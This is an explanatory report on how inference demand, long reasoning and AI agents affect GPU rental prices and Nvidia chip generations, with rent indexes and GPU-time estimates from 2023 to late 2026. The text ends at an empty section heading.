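# How test-time compute and inference demand affect GPU rental prices and the timing of new chip generations

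## GPUs, inference and test-time compute: the basics

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens. They also suit large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, because these models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and the multiplications can run side by side. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), programmers also use GPUs because they have spent years building on CUDA, the software platform of the chip designer Nvidia, and leaving it is expensive. People in the industry often use "GPU" for any chip that runs AI models, including some that are not graphics processors.

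Many companies that need GPUs rent them instead of buying. In late 2025, the consultancy Deloitte put the price of a box with about eight GPUs at $300,000 to $500,000, and of a rack with up to 72 of the newest ones at $3 million to $5 million. A GPU bought for $50,000 and used constantly for four years costs about $1.40 an hour, before electricity, premises or profit. The buyer also has to find a building with enough power and cooling, and bears the loss if a much better chip appears a year later. A renter instead pays a price, the rent, for each GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

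### From chip maker to user

Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory that goes with them. The buyers of the finished machines are mostly cloud companies. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and smaller firms that mainly rent out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. AI developers rent the machines, run their models on them and sell the output to end users by subscription or by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word.

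The roles overlap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre for itself, then agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of it, the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, image and video generation, biology, and social media recommendation systems, so the best-known AI companies compete for chips with many other users.

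### Training, inference and memory

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Inference is using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce output. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and the amount of inference grows with the number of users and the length of the outputs they request.

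Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) likens prefill to training, because both have a lot of arithmetic to do at once, which keeps the processor busy. During decode, the processor mostly waits on memory, because it has to fetch the model's weights again for each new token and does very little arithmetic with them each time.

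According to Patel and Singh, the H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It must therefore perform about 300 operations on every byte it reads to stay fully occupied. Decoding for a single user takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, and a weight commonly occupies two bytes, so the chip performs only one operation per byte.

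High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is therefore important. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor and have very wide connections to it. HBM holds the weights, and its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second, limits how fast a chip can generate tokens. Bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs (in 64-bit operations) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

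HBM also has to hold the KV cache. As a model processes a token, it computes two sets of numbers, keys and values, through which later tokens can refer back to it. Storing them saves the work of computing them again, but the chip must reread the whole store for each new token. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × size of each head × tokens × 2,

where the first 2 stands for keys and values and the last for two bytes per number. Everything except the number of tokens is fixed by the model's design, so the cache grows in proportion to the text. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes (GB), Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. Each user needs a separate one.

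Providers recover much of the wasted capacity by batching, which means serving many users at once so that one reading of the weights yields a token for each of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs running Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model with a trillion weights. Reading those weights a thousand times, for a thousand-token answer, takes about 0.87 seconds whether the rack serves one user or 800. Each user with an 8,000-token prompt adds only about half a millisecond for the KV cache. Adding users stops helping at around 870, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With 25,000-token prompts, it stops helping at 130. These are ideal figures, and when Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs, the machines reached about 30% of their rated bandwidth. Still, with longer texts, fewer users can usefully share a machine, and a GPU-hour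 yields fewer tokens.

### The inference inside training

Training now includes a lot of inference. Developers first pretrain the model to predict text from a very large fixed collection, then train it further with reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts many problems, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and the model has to generate new ones for each update because the previous update changed it.

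The share of training time spent on generation depends on what one counts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 49% of the time in a training run, or 58% when the attempts included long reasoning. Earlier measurements collected in the paper range from about 70% to over 90%. Part of the generation time is idle, because a few very long attempts hold up all the others. *SortedRL* (2026) also reports 70%, for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, and identifies HBM bandwidth as the main constraint.

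The division is very different when measured in arithmetic operations. In *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026), generating the attempts accounts for 20% of the operations, scoring them for 20%, and updating the weights for 60%. The two results are compatible because decode occupies a chip for a long time but uses little of its arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI accounts for this gap in its cost estimates by assuming that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a GPU's peak speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining. Time matters more than the operation count for rental prices, because customers pay by the hour whether or not the chip is busy.

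This also makes it harder to divide the world's computing into training and inference. Deloitte expected inference to take about two thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. Its only source for those shares is a January 2025 article by Rodrigo Liang, a co-founder of SambaNova, which sells chips for inference. The shift is plausible, but the exact shares deserve little weight, and they would change considerably depending on whether reinforcement learning is counted as training or inference.

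### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computation that a model uses to perform a task. "Test time" is when a trained model is given new problems. Early chatbots normally began their answer at once, so a hard question took little more computation than an easy one of the same length. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released on 12 September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, rose steadily with the computation used on each problem. The chart plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the computation rather than adding a fixed amount.

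A model reasons for longer by generating more ordinary tokens. It decodes them one by one, and they take up space in the KV cache even when the user never sees them. OpenAI chose to show users only a summary of o1's reasoning. On the day o1 was released, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that it thought for seconds and that the company wanted later versions to think for "hours, days, even weeks" (*o1*, 2024). He added that inference would cost more.

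Another way to use computation is to have the model attempt the same problem many times and then select an answer. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. Unlike the steps in a longer chain of reasoning, separate attempts can run at the same time, so a customer can get an answer sooner by using more GPUs. The method depends on good selection. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points when OpenAI used tests and a scoring function to choose which 50 solutions to submit for each problem, and would have averaged 156 if the solutions had been chosen at random.

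Agents, the most open-ended use, are models that work through a task in many steps, sometimes for hours. At each step, the model runs a program or searches the web, reads the result and chooses what to do next. Each result adds to the text the model must process, so agents take in far more text than they produce. Epoch AI assumes that agent requests have 25,000 or 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, compared with 8,000 for general use. Nvidia says agents consume up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications, but this is a seller's upper bound and a poor guide to the average. As of late 2026, people routinely use extended reasoning and agents with the leading models, and Nvidia markets its newest machines mainly for agents.

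### Chip generations

Nvidia has released a new generation of data-centre GPUs about every two years, with improved versions in between. The table gives the year each chip first shipped. The memory figures for the A100 come from Patel and Singh, those for Hopper and Blackwell from Nvidia's chip comparison, and those for Rubin from Nvidia's product page. Bandwidth is in terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) per second.

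| Generation | GPU | Year | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | 2020 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s |
| Hopper | H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Hopper | H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Blackwell | B200 | 2024 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Blackwell | B300 | 2025 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | Rubin | 2026 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. Nvidia changed only the memory, which improved decode. Published figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth vary because Nvidia raised its target. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Nvidia first advertised 13 TB/s and later aimed for 22 TB/s, and that memory makers had trouble reaching the higher figure.

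Nvidia's main rivals are Google with its TPU chips, Amazon with its Trainium chips, and AMD, whose GPUs come closer to Nvidia's in specifications than in practice. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's chips supply most of the rest.

All these suppliers are expanding quickly, but demand may be growing faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens the world processes was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them, for a model of fixed size, was growing 3.4-fold. The comparison is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing these tokens are, and a small model needs far less computation per token. Capacity can also grow faster than the chips' raw computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run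 agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Even so, GPU rents had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, while Nvidia was promising that Rubin would cut the cost of a token to a tenth of Blackwell's. Do rents rise when inference grows faster than the supply of chips, and does the next generation bring them down?

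## How GPU rents are agreed, measured and have moved since 2023

A GPU's rent depends on who supplies it and how long the customer commits. In July 2026, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) reported H100 prices from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at hyperscalers. Google listed a machine with eight H100s at $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per GPU. Because rents for the same chip vary this much, a claim that GPU rents have risen or fallen means little unless it specifies which rents.

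Hyperscalers charge more for GPUs than their smaller rivals, even though they can raise money more cheaply. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, attribute this partly to business customers who already keep their data and other software with a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers also earn high margins on the rest of their cloud business and price GPUs to match. A press release for Fluence, which itself sells computing power, puts hyperscalers' list prices at nearly twice those of specialised GPU clouds and the median saving from a three-year commitment at 48% (NewsBTC, *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds*, 2026).

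### Short rentals, contracts and long deals

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from April 2026, divides the market into three segments by length of commitment. Short-term rentals last less than three months and include on-demand and spot rental. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can stop at any time. Spot rental is normally cheaper because the provider can take the GPU back at short notice. Many providers use short-term rental to sell GPUs left over from their contracts, though some, such as Runpod and Lambda, have built a business on it.

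AI start-ups and smaller labs rent GPUs on contracts of three months to about three years. They negotiate privately with the provider and typically pay a quarter of the total in advance. A one-year contract for 64 GPUs at $2.35 per GPU-hour comes to about $1.3 million, so the buyer pays roughly $330,000 upfront. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year contract the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market. Customers other than the AI labs use one-year contracts, as do large buyers when they need more GPUs than they have reserved.

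The largest AI labs mostly sign rental contracts for four or five years. A single contract can cover a cluster that draws 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, the Blackwell chips it sells in racks of 72. The lab has a say in the storage and networking and usually runs its own software on the bare machines. The neocloud can use the signed contract to borrow for the same number of years, which removes most of its risk from a fall in market rents before the debt is repaid. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the computing to a lab. The neocloud then borrows on the strength of the hyperscaler's credit rating, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue.

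These long deals make up a very large share of neocloud rentals, and their prices do not follow the market from month to month. A rise in rents affects only the customers who are signing or renewing at the time. It can affect them more strongly because the labs keep the GPUs they already rent. In early 2026, labs were renewing their contracts for H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those GPUs from other customers, and were adding shorter contracts to their long ones. SemiAnalysis knew of H100 contracts that customers had renewed at exactly the rent they agreed two or three years earlier, some for terms running through 2028.

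Bargaining power also shifted to the neoclouds. Until late 2025, they had spare GPUs and competed on price to keep them occupied. By spring 2026, they could choose among customers, ask for larger advance payments and set start dates to suit their own inventory. Some labs were paying more than 20% in advance on contracts of over four years, which had been unusual. These terms make a contract more expensive for the buyer even if the hourly rent stays the same, and a price index does not measure this increase.

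### Why posted prices stay flat and then jump

A provider of on-demand GPUs normally sets a price and leaves it unchanged, so when demand changes, utilisation (the share of its GPUs that customers are renting) changes first. If many GPUs stay unrented, the provider eventually cuts the price. If all of them are rented and the provider believes they would stay rented at a higher price, it raises the price.

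Suppose a provider offers 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour and customers rent 600. If demand grows to 900, the provider's income rises from $1,500 to $2,250 an hour, but the posted price doesn't change. If demand then grows to 1,200, the provider can serve only 1,000 and turns the rest away at the same price until it decides to try $3.00. A chart of posted prices would show no change while demand doubled, then a 20% rise. SemiAnalysis therefore treats utilisation as the best frequent measure of demand for on-demand GPUs.

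Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, however, so once every GPU is rented it no longer shows how much demand is unmet. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU by early 2026. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Customers who already had on-demand GPUs kept them because they feared they couldn't get them back, and some sublet part of their clusters. A GPU can therefore count as occupied even if its renter has little use for it. Prices that can move freely were then better evidence of demand. Customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, which is normally the cheap option.

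### How the indexes are built

Several companies publish indexes that combine these scattered prices into a single number. They collect different prices, and the differences are large enough to change both the level and the timing of a price movement.

Ornn, a start-up building a market for trading computing power, publishes a price index based on completed transactions. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* describes the index as a settled price per hour, and a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* says it uses cleared trades, not list prices copied from websites. The investment firm a16z crypto led Ornn's $33 million funding round, so it has an interest in the index's reputation. A completed trade does prove that somebody paid the price, but any such index covers only the trades its publisher can observe. Most rentals by value are private contracts, and the trades that reach an index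 may come from customers who need GPUs at short notice.

Silicon Data, a market data company, collects prices from many rental platforms. Its daily H100 index used 3.5 million price observations when it launched in May 2025 (Silicon Data, 2025). H100s come in different machines with different networking, so the company adjusts the observations to a standard configuration before combining them. It also has separate H100 and A100 indexes for neoclouds and hyperscalers, according to the product list in its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. Without that separation, a few hyperscaler prices of $11 or $12 could pull up an average made mostly of rents between $2 and $3.

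SemiAnalysis publishes two measures. One is a monthly survey of contract rents with more than 100 participants, including providers, buyers and resellers. SemiAnalysis reports the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks the answers against actual transactions. It arranges some of those transactions itself, because it also helps AI labs find GPUs. This gives it knowledge of private prices that few others have, but also a business interest in the market it measures.

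The other is an hourly composite, which SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes. Software collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, reduces each provider to one price per hour, and averages these prices, giving hyperscalers more weight. For the H100 only, SemiAnalysis also blends in the results of its contract survey, phasing in each new survey so that the index does not jump. If a provider's price is missing for an hour, the software reuses the last one for a limited time. It also rejects implausibly large price changes, which protects the index from errors but could delay a real change, since posted prices sometimes move in large steps.

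Platts, the part of S&P Global best known for oil benchmarks, began publishing its own GPU rental prices in December 2026. In the oil market, its reporters gather bids, offers and completed deals from traders and publish an assessment of the price at a set time of day.

*SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's indexes, describes a chart from late May 2026 that compared Silicon Data's H100 index with Ornn's. The guide calls the difference stark and says Silicon Data's line rose steadily and modestly. Two indexes of the same chip can differ like this and both be accurate, because the price of a new trade reflects a shortage immediately, while a posted price may not change for months.

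### The H100 record from 2023 to April 2026

SemiAnalysis has the longest continuous record of H100 rents, and it reports each kind of rental separately. Each column in the table below is a separate series, in dollars per GPU-hour. The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and the last column gives the midpoint of the one-year range.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract | Midpoint, one-year |
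|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 |
| Second half 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 |
| Q1 2024 | 5.78 | – | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 |
| Q2 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 |
| Q3 2024 | 4.44 | 3.45 | 2.15–2.45 | 2.30 |
| Q4 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| Q1 2025 | 3.60 | 2.70–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 |
| Q2 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 |
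| July 2025 | 2.79 | 2.25–3.00 | 1.70–2.00 | 1.85 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 |
| February 2026 | 2.83 | Sold out | 1.80–2.35 | 2.08 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | Sold out | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

The rent on a one-year contract fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, from $3.05 to $1.70. It then rose by 38% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for inference grew and memory became more expensive. This returned the rent to its level in the second quarter of 2024, still well below where it was in 2023.

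The composite index barely reflects this rise, even though the contract survey is one of its inputs. It was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. The range of posted on-demand prices also stayed the same from October to January, and in February there was nothing left to rent. Someone following only the composite would have missed that H100s became nearly impossible to find during these months.

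The indexes also differ on when rents rose. According to the guide to Silicon Data's indexes, the company's H100 index rose by 10% between December 2025 and January 2026, while its A100 and B200 indexes stayed flat. In March, its B200 index rose by 24% and its H100 index barely changed. In SemiAnalysis's survey, the midpoint price of a one-year H100 contract rose by only 3% from December to January, and by 13% from February to March. Both sources show that rents rose in early 2026, but neither reliably shows the exact month.

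The price gap between short and long commitments has narrowed. In the second half of 2023, the composite was $6.62, more than twice the one-year contract price of $2.98. By March 2026, it was only 19% above the one-year contract price. Customers in 2023 paid the premium to get an H100 immediately and without a commitment. By 2026, the posted price for this kind of rental was much lower, but customers often could not get the GPU.

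### The oversupply of 2024

*$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) is the best-known account of the first fall in rents. Its author, Eugene Cheah, co-founded Featherless.AI, which sells access to models whose weights anyone can download. He dates the arrival of H100s to March 2023. They rented at first for about $4.70 an hour and soon for more than $8, as start-ups hurried to train models that would impress their next investors. Nvidia told investors in a presentation that year that there was a market for renting H100s at $4 an hour. By the start of 2024, several providers were charging about $2.85. In August 2024, renters could get a few H100s for days or weeks at auction for $1 to $2 an hour each.

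Much of the new supply arrived after the rush had passed, because customers who ordered H100s in 2023 waited six months or longer for them. Many start-ups had also signed contracts of three to five years, often paying half or all of the price in advance, to get GPUs sooner. Some finished training their models and no longer needed a cluster. Others gave up on training from scratch once Meta released Llama 3 and other good open-weight models appeared. Adapting an existing model usually takes one eight-GPU machine, or four at most, while training a new one takes at least sixteen machines.

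These companies had already paid for their GPUs, so any income from the unused time was better than none. They offered it through resellers and undercut the providers they had rented from. The largest developers were also moving to their own clusters, which freed capacity on the public clouds. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams in the world were seeking sixteen or more H100 machines to train a model, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. The estimate is rough, but it explains why the rent of small clusters fell so far. The supply consisted of training clusters, while customers increasingly wanted a few GPUs for inference, which cheaper chips from Nvidia and AMD could also handle.

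Cheah also expected an H100's owner to lose money if the rent started below $1.65 an hour. The calculation assumed that the GPU cost about $50,000 to buy and install, without electricity, and was in constant use for five years while the rent gradually fell by half. A rent that starts at $1.65 and declines evenly to half that averages about $1.24. Over the 43,800 hours in five years, it brings in about $54,000, which leaves little after the GPU and its electricity are paid for. The owner needed at least $2.85 an hour to do better than the stock market.

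Cheah concluded from this that investors should not buy new H100s. Rents for small clusters were falling by 40% a year or more, and new clusters entering the market late might never be profitable. Cheah expected large clusters with fast networking to keep commanding a premium, at $2.90 an hour or more, and thought that cheap GPUs might lead to many new applications built on open-weight models. Featherless.AI buys GPU time and so stood to gain from low rents, but the prices Cheah quoted were real offers.

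Patel and Nishball described the same trend in October 2024, reporting that on-demand H100 rents had fallen markedly within a single month. According to SemiAnalysis, most observers expected until late 2025 that Hopper rents would drop considerably once Blackwell, with its much lower cost of computing, arrived in quantity. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years, arguing that the chips would be worth little long before then.

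This view was largely right for a year. The one-year contract price fell 26%, from $2.30 in the third quarter of 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, though more slowly than Cheah's 40%. Prices then rose. On Cheah's assumption of a gradual halving, an H100 that rented for $2.00 on a one-year contract in late 2024 should have rented for about $1.70 by April 2026, but it actually rented for about $2.40.

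The reported collapse from $8 to $2 an hour also compares the price of an H100 in the worst of the shortage with the price paid at auction for small amounts of spare time. SemiAnalysis's one-year contract price fell by 23% between the second half of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, and its composite fell by 33%. The sources also differ on the starting price. Cheah wrote that providers in 2023 were asking more than $4 an hour for commitments of three to five years, while SemiAnalysis's survey has one-year contracts at about $3 in the same period. Start-ups desperate for GPUs may have paid far more than the middle half of the market, which is the range SemiAnalysis reports.

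### Rents in the rest of 2026

Prices for Blackwell GPUs climbed in the spring. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026), a Taiwanese report that cites CNBC, puts the B200 at $6.11 an hour on Ornn's index on 30 May. By late June the price had fallen back, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would pass that peak again. SemiAnalysis's composite for the B200 had stood at $3.68 in April. Some of the difference may be a real increase over the intervening weeks. The rest is likely because customers who needed a B200 quickly were paying well above the posted prices. The composite's weighting cannot explain it, since hyperscalers count for more in the composite and charge more, which would raise its price.

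EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared two measures of H100 rents in mid-October. An index of neocloud transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised rate was $3.53, or 29% higher. The median came from 36 listings by 34 providers. In a sample this small, a few new or withdrawn listings can shift the median even if no provider changes its price.

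The most recent detailed readings, for 28 November, come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which gave implied rents of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The B300, which has more memory, cost 14% more than the B200, down from about 27% a week earlier. Rents for the H100 and H200 rose during the week.

The table lists the 2026 readings for each chip. Rows with different measures do not form a series. The B200 figures of $3.68 and $9.52, for example, come from different indexes, so the gap between them cannot be read as a price increase.

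| GPU | Measure | Date | Rent per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract, surveyed range | April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |
| H100 | Neocloud transaction index | Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 |
| H100 | Median advertised rate | 12–18 October 2026 | $3.53 |
| B200 | Composite weighted to hyperscalers | April 2026 | $3.68 |
| B200 | Index of completed trades | 30 May 2026 | $6.11 |
| B200 | Implied rent | 28 November 2026 | $9.52 |
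| B300 | Implied rent | 28 November 2026 | $10.85 |

Reports about the market changed quickly in the autumn. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, SemiAnalysis's rating of GPU clouds, said that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). Toward the end of the year, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The weekly rise in B200, H100 and H200 rents in late November does not fit easily with a general fall. However, rents can fall in some parts of the market while rising in others, and a single week is weak evidence of a trend.

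In early December 2026, published readings of the rent for one B200 ranged from about $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. For a company renting 64 of them, the difference is about $107,000 a month. It also matters to a lender who values a neocloud's GPUs by the rent they could earn, because the higher reading implies about a third more income from the same GPUs.

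## How longer reasoning and agents turn into demand for chips

At $8 an hour, within the range of B200 rental prices in early December 2026, a second of GPU time costs about a fifth of a cent. A short chatbot answer takes less than a second of GPU time, while a long piece of reasoning can take half a minute. The difference depends on how many tokens the model generates and how much memory the chip has to read for each one.

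### Counting operations

The usual estimate of the computation per token starts with N, the number of weights that a model uses for each token. The model multiplies each of these weights by a number and adds the result to a running total, so Epoch AI estimates that one token takes about 2N operations. Many large models contain separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so N counts only the active weights. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations.

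Training takes about three times as many operations per token. The model first processes the text as in normal use, which takes 2N operations per token. The training software then works backwards through the calculation to find how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction, which takes about another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, the number of tokens at which serving the model has taken as many operations as training it. For a model with 100 billion active weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the figures are:

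- training: 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations
- serving one token: 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10¹¹ operations
- tokens served when the two are equal: 45 trillion

Model size cancels out, so a larger model trained on the same amount of text reaches this point after the same number of tokens.

Forty-five trillion tokens is not very many by the standards of 2026. Epoch AI cites Google's statement that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second across all its products, which adds up to 45 trillion in ten and a half hours. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. These totals cover many models, most of them probably smaller than the one in the example, and they include input tokens that the provider may have stored from an earlier request and not had to reprocess. Even so, serving a popular model can easily take more operations than its original training run.

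### GPU time for a short and a long answer

The operation count is a poor guide to how many GPUs a provider needs, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading memory. Epoch AI corrected its theoretical estimates with results from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark of AI chips. The corrected figures can be used to estimate how much GPU time an answer takes.

Suppose a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs serves 1,000 users of Kimi K2.6 at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the KV cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token. The rack's rated memory bandwidth is 576 terabytes a second. If it achieves 30% of that, as in the benchmark runs, it reads about 173 terabytes a second. Communication and scheduling add about 5 milliseconds to each step, in which every user receives one token.

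If the answers are 500 tokens long, each user's text averages 8,250 tokens while the model is writing, and its cache averages 0.29 GB. At every step, the rack reads 500 GB of weights and 290 GB of cache, which takes 4.6 milliseconds. The delay brings each step to 9.6 milliseconds, so 500 steps take 4.8 seconds. Dividing the time of 72 GPUs among 1,000 users gives 0.34 GPU-seconds per answer. Processing the prompt adds about 0.11 GPU-seconds.

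If the answers are 30,000 tokens long, mostly reasoning that the user never sees, the text averages 23,000 tokens and the cache averages 0.8 GB. Each step now takes 12.6 milliseconds, and the rack has to perform 30,000 steps.

| | 500-token answer | 30,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed, with the prompt | 8,500 | 38,000 |
| Data read at each step | 790 GB | 1,305 GB |
| Time per step | 9.6 ms | 12.6 ms |
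| GPU time per answer | 0.46 s | 27 s |
| Cost at $8 per GPU-hour | 0.1 cents | 6 cents |

The long answer takes 4.5 times as many operations as the short one by the 2N formula, but about 60 times as much GPU time. The formula doesn't distinguish between prefill and decode.

A provider can reduce both figures with speculative decoding. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one step, keeping those it would have written itself. Epoch AI estimates that this can triple decode speed. The short answer would then take about 0.23 GPU-seconds and the long one about 9, or 40 times as much. These figures are all estimates for one model on one machine. The benchmark runs they rest on varied widely, and before the correction the theoretical figures were on average five times too optimistic.

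Repeated sampling is cheaper per token than long reasoning because the chip reads less cache. Ten separate attempts of 3,000 tokens contain as many tokens as one chain of 30,000, but the context in each attempt, including the prompt, averages only 9,500 tokens. The chip therefore reads about 41% as much cache for the ten attempts as for the single chain.

Longer prompts have an even larger effect on how many tokens the world's chips can produce. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 25,000 tokens of input, the figure falls to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it falls to 500 million. Making the input 16 times as long therefore cuts each GPU's rate from about 5,900 tokens a second to about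 150, a fortieth as many. Part of the loss comes from processing the longer prompt, and part from reading a longer cache for every token generated.

### Agents

Agents typically send models very long inputs. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced a version of InferenceX that replays real agent sessions instead of fixed-length requests. They recorded 393 sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In tests of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and one request in ten had more than 272,000 tokens of input. Requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, average about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. SemiAnalysis staff are probably heavier users than most, so the sessions are better evidence of how programming agents work than of how the average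 agent does.

Most of the 88,000 tokens were in the previous request, so if their KV cache is still in memory, the model needs to process only the new ones. In the recorded sessions, more than 95% of the input can come from the cache, which leaves about 4,400 tokens to process. If the provider has deleted the cache to make room for other users, the chip has to process all 88,000 again, which is twenty times the work.

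An agent therefore occupies memory even when it is not generating anything, for example while it waits for a program to finish. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on eight B300s, whose own memory held the cache of about 43 million tokens and supplied 91% of the input. Eight B200s, which have less memory, held about 22 million tokens. With 196 sessions, their memory supplied only 73% of the input, and the server's slower, ordinary memory supplied nearly 20%. In this test, a GPU could support roughly 25 to 50 agents at a time. A provider that wants to serve more has to buy more memory or accept slower answers.

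In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had taken 88 hours to find a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. If each GPU ran 50 agents, the work would take 200 GPUs and about 18,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $140,000 at $8 per GPU-hour.

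The real figure was probably higher, because an agent working on mathematics writes far more than 413 tokens between tool calls. If all 10,000 agents wrote 35 tokens a second continuously, they would need about 2,300 GPUs, at the 150 tokens a second per GPU that Epoch AI calculates for very long inputs. That would cost about $1.6 million, or more if OpenAI's model is much larger than Kimi K2.6. This is still a small part of OpenAI's computing, but a thousand such projects running at once would use about two thirds of the 3.4 million Blackwell GPUs Nvidia had sold in racks by the end of 2025.

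According to Quilici and colleagues, long agent sessions have dominated commercial providers' traffic since Claude Code became popular in late 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT.

### Training more or thinking longer

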